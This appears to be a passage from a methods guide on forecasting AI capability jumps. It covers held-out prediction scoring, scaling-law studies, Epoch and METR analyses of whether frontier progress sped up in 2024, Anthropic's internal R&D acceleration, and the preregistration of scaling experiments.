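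A jump that moves when the format changes could reflect a separate mechanism for each format. Elhelo and colleagues searched inside several models for components that supported one fact in one format. In a representative test, switching these components off reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%, but changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, by at most 8%. A model may therefore learn the same fact more than once, at different points in training. Each format could then have its own real break, and a crossed design would show that the break moves but not that a pass mark caused it.

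## Which model predicts scales and tasks it has not seen?

Even after retesting the saved models under new prompts and formats, a researcher may still have two explanations that fit every score. A stricter test is to hide some of the results, fit each statistical model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the hidden results. A parameter that only helped to fit noise usually makes these predictions worse, so a more flexible model doesn't automatically predict better.

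### What to hold out

Different explanations are at risk depending on which results the researcher hides.

| Held out | What each statistical model must predict | What the result tests |
|---|---|---|
| The largest models | Scores above the fitted sizes | Whether the trend below the jump continues, as the smooth and threshold models assume |
| Sizes near the jump | Scores inside the gap | Whether the rise is gradual or sudden |
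| Whole tasks | The size at which a new task takes off | Whether a shared scoring rule or a shared change in the models sets the timing |
| Runs with new seeds | The share of runs that succeed | Whether chance between runs produced the jump |

Held-out tasks distinguish the threshold and breakpoint models most directly. Suppose accuracy on each of ten tasks that seem to need the same skill jumped at 1,000 units of compute. On an eleventh task, the researcher tests only small AI models, whose mean margins are −2, −1.5 and −1 logits at 1, 10 and 100 units. The threshold model extends this trend to zero and predicts that greedy accuracy will reach 50% at 10,000 units. A breakpoint model with one shared mechanism predicts a jump at 1,000. Testing AI models trained with 1,000 and 10,000 units would show which prediction is closer.

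Researchers can also hold out models by release date, as Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has done. Whatever the split, they have to set it before seeing the results.

### Interpolation and extrapolation can disagree

The GPT-3 scores on three-digit addition show that predictions can depend heavily on how the data are split. The table gives the predictions of a straight line fitted to the log-odds of a correct answer.

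| Models used for fitting | Model predicted | Prediction | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six smallest | 13 billion | 1.3% | 8.4% |
| Six smallest | 175 billion | 3.9% | 80.4% |
| All except 13 billion | 13 billion | 7.6% | 8.4% |

The straight line extrapolates badly but interpolates well. Including the 175-billion model in the fit more than doubles the line's slope, which brings it close to the hidden score of the 13-billion model. That match is partly luck, because the same line predicts 4.0% for the 6.7-billion model, which scored only 0.9%. A line that changes slope at 6.7 billion predicts 3.3% for the hidden score, which is further off. One hidden point is weak evidence, and hiding each size in turn would be a better test.

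The breakpoint model can estimate the slopes on both sides of a break with data from both sides. But data from only the six smallest models contain no information about the position or size of a later break, so the model's best prediction is the same straight line, and it fails in the same way.

### Scoring the predictions

A prediction of 30% should lose more credit for being wrong by 40 points than by 10. The log score does this by adding up the natural logarithms of the probabilities that a statistical model gave to what actually happened. If it predicted a success rate p, and k of m answers were right, then

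log score = k × ln(p) + (m − k) × ln(1 − p)

and a score closer to zero is better. The Brier score can also grade a statistical model's predictions. Here it is the average squared difference between p and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is again better.

Suppose a held-out AI model gets 70 of 100 items right. One statistical model predicted 30% and another predicted 80%.

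| Prediction | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −95.0 | 0.37 |
| 80% | −63.9 | 0.22 |
| 70%, the best possible | −61.1 | 0.21 |

The log scores differ by about 31, so the results are about 30 trillion (e³¹) times as probable under the 80% prediction.

Under both the log score and the Brier score, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The log score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. If a breakpoint model predicts exactly 0% accuracy below the break, one lucky correct answer there makes its log score minus infinity, while the Brier score for that item is only 1. A researcher using the log score should therefore include a small rate of lucky answers in the model's predictions.

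Interval coverage is the share of prediction intervals that contain the actual result. For 90% intervals, it should be about 90%. Checking this takes many predictions, because even ten sound intervals have a 35% chance of all containing the result. Width also matters, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the result.

### Why 100 answers are not 100 tests

The figure of 30 trillion to one assumes that the 100 answers are independent, but they all come from one training run with one seed. To allow for this, each statistical model can predict a bell curve of possible log-odds, centred on its prediction of 30% or 80%, with a width equal to the variation between runs. The probability of getting 70 right is then an average over that curve.

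| Standard deviation between runs, in log-odds | Approximate size near 70% accuracy | Odds in favour of the 80% prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 30 trillion to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 points | 70 billion to 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 points | 80 to 1 |
| 1 | 21 points | 3.5 to 1 |

On an ordinary benchmark, where scores differ by two points or less between seeds, the evidence remains overwhelming. Near a jump it may almost disappear, because runs of the same size can succeed or fail, as with the small models of Baherwani and colleagues. If one prediction is that 30% of such runs succeed and the other is that 80% do, one successful run favours the higher prediction by only 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1, however many questions it answers.

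Extra runs restore much of the evidence. With a standard deviation of 1, five independent runs that each got 70 items right would raise the odds from 3.5 to 1 to about 500 to 1.

### Predicting an ability while every model is at chance

Extrapolation is hardest when all the available models are still guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get useful information from such models. When they fine-tuned models on a task, accuracy began to rise in weaker models than it did with prompting alone, and more training examples moved the take-off further. They described this with

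accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where L is pre-training loss, E is the loss at which accuracy takes off, B is the floor and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The other letters are constants. Setting D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted take-off without fine-tuning.

They fitted these formulas to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested the predictions on 7- and 13-billion-parameter models from the same series. On all four benchmarks, the predicted take-off was within 0.1 nats of the true one. The method gave successful predictions from models trained with a fraction of the compute needed for take-off:

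| Benchmark | Compute needed for take-off, relative to the largest model used for the prediction |
|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

This is an impressive result for models that scored near chance, but 0.1 nats is not always a small error. In a separate forecast for a programming test, Snell and colleagues estimated that 0.15 nats separated a 70-billion-parameter model from one with about 325 billion parameters. They also compared alternative formulas on the same four benchmarks, so they had no separate held-out test for their choice of formula.

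Their formula has a corner at E, so it is a breakpoint model that gets the missing information about the break from fine-tuning. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already has. A correct prediction therefore doesn't show that a new mechanism caused the jump.

A flat average can also hide trends that help with forecasting. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models and sorted questions by how well the weaker models did on them. On six multiple-choice tasks where performance jumped, results on hard questions tended to fall with scale and then rise, while results on easy questions tended to rise, fall and rise again. These opposing trends roughly cancelled out until both turned upwards.

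One hard question asked where heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave the correct option a probability of 18% and gave 29% to an option that would have been right without the word "doesn't". A model that learns to recognise the subject before it learns to handle the negation could get worse at first.

Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the jump. They averaged the two curves and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, but an S-curve fitted to overall accuracy did not.

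However, they located the jump by hand and chose curve shapes to match the patterns they had seen. More flexible curves often predicted badly. Sorting the questions by the small models' results may also have created part of the pattern. If those models did well on some questions through luck or a shared bias, later models would tend to do worse on them, and better on the questions where the small models had been unlucky. That would move the two groups in opposite directions, but it wouldn't explain why both eventually improved.

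### Predicting stronger and later models

Combining model families fills gaps that a single family leaves. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected standard benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families and found that three combined measures of capability captured about 97% of the variation. They used a logistic curve to predict performance on other tasks from these measures.

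By default, the researchers fitted the curve to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. They tested four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For arithmetic, they cut the compute limit to a quarter, because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. The curves predicted the stronger models' scores accurately, and much better than curves based on training compute did. The researchers also published their fitted formulas, which accurately predicted the scores of models released later, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

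This is good evidence that performance on these tasks rises smoothly with general capability. It is weaker evidence about scale, because the horizontal axis consists of other test results. If every ability jumped at the same model size, the jump might not show at all in a plot of one ability against the others. Ruan and colleagues found that their main capability measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family, which is evidence against a shared jump. But many families contain only a few model sizes, so a break could fall between those sizes.

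Compute alone is a poor predictor when training data changes. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture on different data mixtures. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on several tasks. They then learned a weight for each token in a set of validation texts so that the weighted loss would match benchmark accuracy. They fitted the weights on smaller models and predicted the accuracy of larger ones with a mean squared error of about 0.001, or a typical error of about three percentage points. Because they chose the weights to match accuracy, only the held-out predictions are evidence that the weighted loss is a useful latent score.

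In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the relationship between compute and accuracy holds over time. For each compute budget, they estimated the score that 98% of models do not exceed after further training such as instruction tuning. They fitted an S-curve to this boundary in one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult maths problems, more new models exceeded the boundary than expected, so the old curve had become too low.

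Coverage is a weak test here, because a useless boundary set at 100% accuracy would cover every model and miss the target coverage by only two percentage points. The researchers therefore also used pinball loss, which penalises a boundary for being too high as well as too low. On later models, the S-curve's loss was about 21% lower than that of a constant boundary that ignored compute. A more flexible rising curve did equally well, so the S-shape was not necessary for this result.

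Zhang and colleagues compared periods only over the range of compute that the periods shared. Their results show that a boundary can remain useful for later models, but not whether a curve fitted to small budgets can predict a jump at larger ones. The boundary also combines many model families, so a stronger model from one family could hide a jump in another.

### How often the predictions fail

A few successful forecasts could make performance seem more predictable than it is. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, changed direction, rose suddenly, showed no trend or was very noisy.

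This doesn't mean that 61% of tasks have a break in the latent score. The researchers counted a task as predictable if accuracy was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of loss. They put S-shaped curves in a separate category because these are hard to extrapolate, but a threshold effect would often produce that shape. Some failures also depended on the set-up. In one study, CommonsenseQA scores changed direction with scale, but they improved smoothly in another study that used different models and a different number of answer choices.

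Poor training settings can make small models misleading too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula for training loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it at 67 to 134 million, and tested it at 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings (such as learning rate) per model size, they found no usable trend. With 64 the trend was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it predicted the held-out losses accurately.

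Small models were harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tunes every size only lightly, the smaller models may fall further short of their best performance, which would make the curve rise too steeply. Before taking a failed extrapolation as evidence of a break, a researcher should check whether better settings improve the small models.

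With careful tuning, the predictions worked over roughly a tenfold increase in size, but formulas fitted to independent samples of runs gave very different predictions further out. Lourie and colleagues recommend using a few widely spaced sizes to estimate a smooth trend, but that design would be poor for locating a break.

### What a correct prediction supports

The threshold model gains the most support when a researcher uses a continuous measurement from small models, such as their margins, to predict the scale at which performance will take off on several new tasks, and larger models match those predictions. A later break in the trend could produce the same result only if it happened to fall at the predicted point on every task. Hu and colleagues' forecasts from very low success rates come close to such a test, although they covered only a small increase in model size.

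A failed threshold prediction is harder to interpret. The latent score may have changed slope, but the developer may also have changed the training data, or the small models may have been badly tuned. Even if a smooth model fails, a breakpoint model may not have predicted the jump either.

A breakpoint model can outscore a smooth model by giving some probability to both outcomes. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that the smooth trend will continue and a 10% chance of a break, after which any task score is equally likely. If the trend continues, its log score is at most 0.11 lower than the smooth model's, since ln(0.9) is −0.105. If the task score jumps far above the trend, its log score can be much higher. This would be evidence that the smooth model's forecast was too narrow, but any other model that gave more probability to large deviations would also have scored better.

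Predicting where a break will occur requires data from near the break or some other source of information. Caballero and colleagues made most of their successful extrapolations by using data that already covered the region around a break to predict what happened beyond it. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a more general formula and also concludes that the fitted points must come close enough to a break for the formula to extrapolate past it.

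Knowing the mechanism can give earlier warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) demonstrated this with small two-layer networks. Howe trained 30 networks that differed only in their seeds and watched for the previous-token head, which forms before an induction head can work. Its appearance predicted when each network would start to copy repeated sequences, typically 975 training steps in advance. For the 15 seeds not used in calibration, every prediction interval contained the true time. A rule based on training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

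The same rule worked on networks with a different width and on a new artificial language. It failed on a language designed to make previous-token heads useful for another purpose, raising a false alarm in all ten networks whose training prevented them from learning to copy. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring early signs of copying in the network's output. These forecasts concern training time rather than model size, and they depended on earlier research that had identified the precursor. If nobody has worked out the mechanism behind an ability, a researcher wouldn't know which part of the network to watch.

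## A live case: did frontier AI progress speed up in 2024?

A breakpoint can also appear when capability is plotted against release date. Here each point is a model that set a record when it came out, and the question is whether records began to rise faster in 2024. Release date is harder to work with than model size because nobody can repeat the year's model development with new random seeds, and developers change size, data and training method from one release to the next.

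Most of the debate relies on two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the logistic formula of Ho and colleagues to combine results from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. Its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs to do it.

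### A break in April 2024

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the record on its index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. It kept the 17 of 149 models that had set a record, then fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible break dates. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, or roughly 90%. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

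The evidence for a break in the index is weaker than it looks. The two-line model had an AIC 5.2 points lower than a single line, but with only 17 data points, the small-sample correction reduces that difference to about 1.6. The gain in fit corresponds to a test statistic of about 9, which would be decisive if the break date had been chosen in advance but is borderline when the date is found by searching the data. Epoch also didn't compare the two-line model with a smooth exponential curve. Ho and colleagues had described an earlier version of the index with a single straight line.

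The date of the break is also uncertain. When Epoch resampled the data, the 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Many people credit reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, with the acceleration.

### Four metrics and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more thorough test. It covers four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fits eight curves to each metric, where y is the score and t is time in years.

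| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant speed |
| Reasoning split | Separate a and b for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a new speed with reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break, whichever has the lower BIC | At most one change of speed, at an unknown date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
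| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speed that rises at a constant rate |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Speed that grows by a fixed percentage a year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | A score that becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

They compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates real forecasting:

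1. Fit each curve to the early releases only.
2. Predict all the later ones and record the errors.
3. Add one more release to the fitting data and repeat.

The researchers measured errors for the next release and for all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They chose six months as the main horizon beforehand, so they couldn't pick whichever horizon favoured a break. They also prepared the data in four ways, because more frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Their main conclusions held in all four.

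Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. A single line did best on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break.

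Several of the gradually accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the split. To see which ones were close, the researchers removed one release at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and ranked the curves again. They counted a curve as "best-performing" if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials.

Epoch calls this stability analysis an approximate technique "rather than a formal statistical test". It shows whether the ranking depends on a few releases. With 20 releases or fewer, each removal makes up at least 5% of the trials, so one influential release can bring a curve into the set. The analysis doesn't show how often the split would rank first if progress had never changed speed. Estimating that would require a parametric bootstrap.

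The split also has an advantage over the other curves because it uses each model's type as well as its date. Nobody could fit a line for reasoning models before any existed, so the split's success is evidence that the faster trend continued, but not that anyone could have predicted it.

### Did later models stay on the line?

Epoch AI updated the index in September 2026. In its new fit, the record among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. As a simple check on whether the earlier trend held, the table uses the published scores to compare the four records set in 2026 with predictions from two straight lines fitted only to models released by December 2025.

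| Model | Release in 2026 | Actual score | Line through 9 reasoning models | Line through all 14 records since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February | 156.2 | 156.2 | 155.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March | 158.6 | 157.2 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 159.0 | 157.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 160.7 | 159.5 |

The reasoning line predicts better, with a typical error of 1.8 points compared with 2.7 for the other line. The difference is small because nine of the 14 models on the other line are reasoning models too. The single line is wrong mainly about earlier models, since it puts GPT-4 at 118 when the actual score is 126. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results arrive, so this is not a pure forecast.

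After June the record stopped rising for a while. Two strong models released in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored about two points below Epoch's trend line. Both were inside its 90% prediction band, but neither beat Claude Fable 5. The line predicts a record of 168.8 for 3 December 2026, with a band from 165.2 to 175.0, so the models released in the autumn can test the trend.

### Were reasoning models the cause?

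The case for a new mechanism is that developers began using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to teach models to reason at length before answering. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, which are the subjects where Epoch found the acceleration.

Two models released three days apart offer some support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, scored 141.8. GPT-4.5, which came out three days later and isn't a reasoning model, scored 137.6. The gap is equal to about eight months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. A general speed-up across the industry wouldn't explain it, although the models came from different companies, which could.

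The dates fit less well, because a break in April 2024 comes five months before the first reasoning model. Part of the mismatch probably comes from the method, which forced the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, two connected lines can reproduce it only by bending earlier. Epoch's separate lines from September 2026, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024.

But non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up before September 2024. GPT-4 set a record in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then added 3.5 points in under four months, a rate of about 11 points a year. The non-reasoning trend is therefore slow partly because it averages a long pause after GPT-4 with a much faster period. These scores are imprecise (the 90% interval for Claude 3 Opus is almost seven points wide), but they suggest that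 reasoning models were not the only cause of the speedup.

Even the part of the speed-up that coincides with reasoning models has several possible causes. Epoch points out that developers increased the computation used to answer each question, relied more on reinforcement learning, and had models produce reasoning tokens, all within a few months, so release dates can't separate the effects of these changes. Researchers could separate them by experiment, for example by giving one model different limits on how long it may reason, or by training two copies of a model, only one of them with the extra reinforcement learning. Neither experiment would identify a new computation inside the network, which is the stricter meaning of a new mechanism.

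### Could the measures have changed instead?

The ECI has no natural unit, so a different vertical scale could turn its bend into a straight line. The index also treats ability as a single number, and Ho and colleagues found that this sometimes fails. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one about identifying places from images.

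Researchers also choose benchmarks based on what current models can do. A test that all models pass or all models fail is useless for ranking them, so people keep writing new ones. If the tests written since 2024 focus more on multi-step mathematics and programming, which reasoning models do well, the index could start rising faster even if broader ability had improved at a steady pace.

The time horizon would share this problem, since METR's tasks are mostly about software. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker confirmation than if they used unrelated tasks. WeirdML, the nearest thing to an outside check, showed no acceleration but had little statistical power to detect one.

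A revision of METR's tasks shows how much the choice of test can matter. METR increased the set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Time horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
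| Time horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

With the new tasks, growth since 2023 looks about a quarter faster, although the models did not change. That is a large effect compared with the 40% acceleration that Epoch had found. But growth since 2024 is about 1.5 times as fast as growth since 2023 on both sets of tasks, so the revision did not remove the acceleration. This is only a partial check, because most of the tasks are the same in both sets.

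The newest models are too capable for METR's tests to measure precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a doubling time of 131 days predicts about 8 hours and one of 89 days predicts about 9. Both fall within the interval, so the result is compatible with either doubling time. By October 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the doubling time since 2023 was almost unchanged at about 129 days, but several newer models had no time horizon estimate.

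### A curve that levels off

The same time horizons can also support the conclusion that growth is slowing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 frontier models released up to November 2025. Its inflection point, after which growth slows, is 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

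That comparison is biased against the exponential, as the three researchers acknowledge. They measured errors in minutes, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the minutes. In minutes, a 10% error on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 256 to the sum of squared errors, while an error as large as GPT-2's whole horizon, about two seconds, adds almost nothing. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and the researchers tested it on the same data they had used to fit it. They present the S-curve as a plausible alternative, not a refutation.

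Later results count against this curve. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at the inflection point. Time horizons in June 2025 were around 110 minutes on the original tasks and 160 minutes on the revised ones, so the maximum would be roughly four to five and a half hours. The best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is at least twice that maximum, though the lower end of its interval is less than twice the maximum.

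Ge and his co-authors also proposed a version in which a model's time horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. This gives the new-mechanism explanation a precise form and implies that progress will level off unless another breakthrough arrives. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the two can only be distinguished using later models, which are hard to measure with METR's tasks.

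### A second acceleration at Anthropic

Evidence from inside Anthropic points to faster growth. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, and scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

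METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but says this figure is very uncertain. If AI's contribution grows over time, the index should bend upwards gradually, and October 2025 would be a convenient dividing line rather than a true breakpoint.

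The estimate depends on which models the researchers include. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because METR also includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in speed. The unreleased models make a change in slope more likely, but outsiders can't test them.

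Epoch's public scores provide a rough check on Anthropic's own index. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until June 2026. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, which is close to the company's figure. But Anthropic's best public score did not rise in July or August, and including those months lowers the ratio to 1.3. Because two months change the ratio this much, the apparent acceleration is hard to distinguish from the effect of irregular release dates.

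People can easily mistake two charts for independent evidence, as the case of Claude Mythos shows. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared a chart that showed Mythos on trend with one that showed it as about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader then pointed out to Todd that both charts used Anthropic's own scores, and that one chart showed them converted to Epoch's scale.

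METR adds that its estimate may exaggerate the real improvement, because Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts in a statement that this makes the work harder to check, but says the details could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

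Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examined data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. The length of real tasks that the models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This suggests that an acceleration on well-defined tasks may be much smaller on the messier work people actually do, but five months of data from one company can't settle whether progress sped up in 2024.

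## Registering the test in advance and reaching a calibrated verdict

Several answers about the 2024 speed-up depended on choices that analysts could make after seeing the curve, such as which models to count and whether to include two quiet months. Preregistration prevents this by requiring the researcher to publish the hypotheses and the planned measurements and analysis, with a date stamp, before collecting the results.

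Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how much the choice of model, prompt, question and data-cleaning rule can change a result. The test case was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of these choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models from different families that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

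Researchers have similar freedom in a scaling study. With four metrics, three prompts and two rules for excluding bad runs, they can draw 24 curves from the same models. Searching among these curves raises the false-positive rate, just as searching for the position of a break does. A reader who sees only the chosen curve can't tell how much the rate has risen.

*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration. Vaccaro argues that it is useful even when anyone can rerun an experiment for a dollar, because cheap reruns make it easier to search for a result, and published code reveals only the analysis the researcher kept. Researchers could still explore first and register afterwards, so Vaccaro would make them disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried, though a dishonest researcher could lie. In a scaling study, researchers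 can guard against this better by registering predictions for models that nobody has trained yet.

### What to fix, and why

| Fix in advance | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Scale axis and the sizes on it | The researcher switches from parameters to compute because the jump looks sharper |
| Tasks | Tasks without a jump disappear from the report |
| A continuous metric on the same items, such as the margin | The researcher picks whichever metric looks smooth, or whichever looks broken |
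| Prompts, decoding and scorers | The prompt suits the largest model because the researcher tuned it there |
| Exclusions for crashed runs, refusals and malformed answers | Runs that spoil the pattern become "failed runs" |
| Seeds per size | Training stops when the curve looks right |
| Held-out sizes and tasks | The test results leak into the fit |
| Rival models, their priors and the range of possible break positions | One side gets a more flexible curve, or the break moves to where the noise is |
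| Primary score | The researcher chooses between AIC, BIC and held-out log score after seeing all three |
| Smallest break that matters | A large study announces a trivial break |
| Rule for an undecided verdict | A narrow win becomes a finding |

The registration has to include the prompts word for word. It also has to identify each model by its exact version or, if the weights are public, by a hash, which is a short code computed from the weights file that changes if the file does.

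A clear criterion is useful only if the study can test it. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) predicted that a score for handling emotions would rise gradually with model size, and stated that a breakpoint would refute this. It then declared the prediction definitively falsified from the results of three models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Three points can't rule out a smooth curve, and the paper notes that fitting a broken scaling law takes at least five model sizes.

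A registered plan can still allow changes. Vaccaro describes staged designs, in which the researcher writes down the conditions for each change beforehand. A scaling study might state that if every model scores below 1%, the team will switch to an easier set of questions named in the plan.

### Howe's registered forecasts

The forecasts by Howe of when small networks learn to copy repeated sequences are the most complete precedent. Howe published each rule in a public code repository before training the networks that would test it. The main rule had three parts:

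- **Event.** A network has learned to copy when repetition improves its predictions by at least 2 nats at two consecutive checks.
- **Alarm.** The forecast begins when the score of the precursor, the previous-token head, reaches 0.10.
- **Forecast.** The event will come between 825 and 1,125 training steps after the alarm.

A rule that always raises an alarm would never miss an event, so Howe also built networks that could not learn to copy. The original set-up had 30 networks that could learn to copy, all with two layers, and 15 that could not. Ten of the 15 were trained on text without any repetition, and the other five had only one layer.

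| Test | Events inside the forecast interval | False alarms in blocked networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, seeds not used for calibration | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Trap language | no interval test | 10 of 10 |

The second and third rows are the strongest evidence, because Howe had frozen every number before those networks existed. In the trap language, the precursor is useful for something other than copying. The first 21 blocked networks produced no false alarms, which would suggest a rate of at most 13%, but the rate in the trap language was 100%. A measured false-alarm rate therefore applies only to the kinds of failure that the researcher thought to build. Howe had registered the trap as an attack on the rule, and had also registered the repair, which was an alarm that also required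 early signs of copying.

Several registered predictions failed. Howe had expected the precursor to form in the blocked networks of the original language too, but it didn't. Howe had also predicted that the precursor would rank the networks better than training loss, but the two tied. The tie showed that ranking was the wrong measure to register, because it ignores how early the warning comes.

The fixed delay also failed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.3 times as long, and halving the batch size had a similar effect. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the event typically came at 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Howe treated this as exploratory, registered an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 for the ratio, and tested it at a new learning rate. The ratios for all five new networks fell inside the interval.

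Howe's study is an excellent template, but its evidence is narrow. Howe, an independent researcher working alone, tested one ability with a known precursor in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. Howe registered the test in a personal repository rather than with a third party. The study is also about when an ability will arrive, so it doesn't distinguish between a threshold effect, a break and chance.

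### Other registered tests

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) comes closer to comparing explanations because it registered opposing predictions. If a circuit with several parts still partly works when incomplete, removing one part should leave 50% to 83% of the ability. If the parts work only together, little should remain. Across seven abilities in three sizes of Pythia model, removing one part left a median of 17%, and all 32 comparisons that could separate the two predictions favoured the second. Removing a random attention head left 100%. Dong also predicted when abilities would appear in six held-out models, with a median error of 5%.

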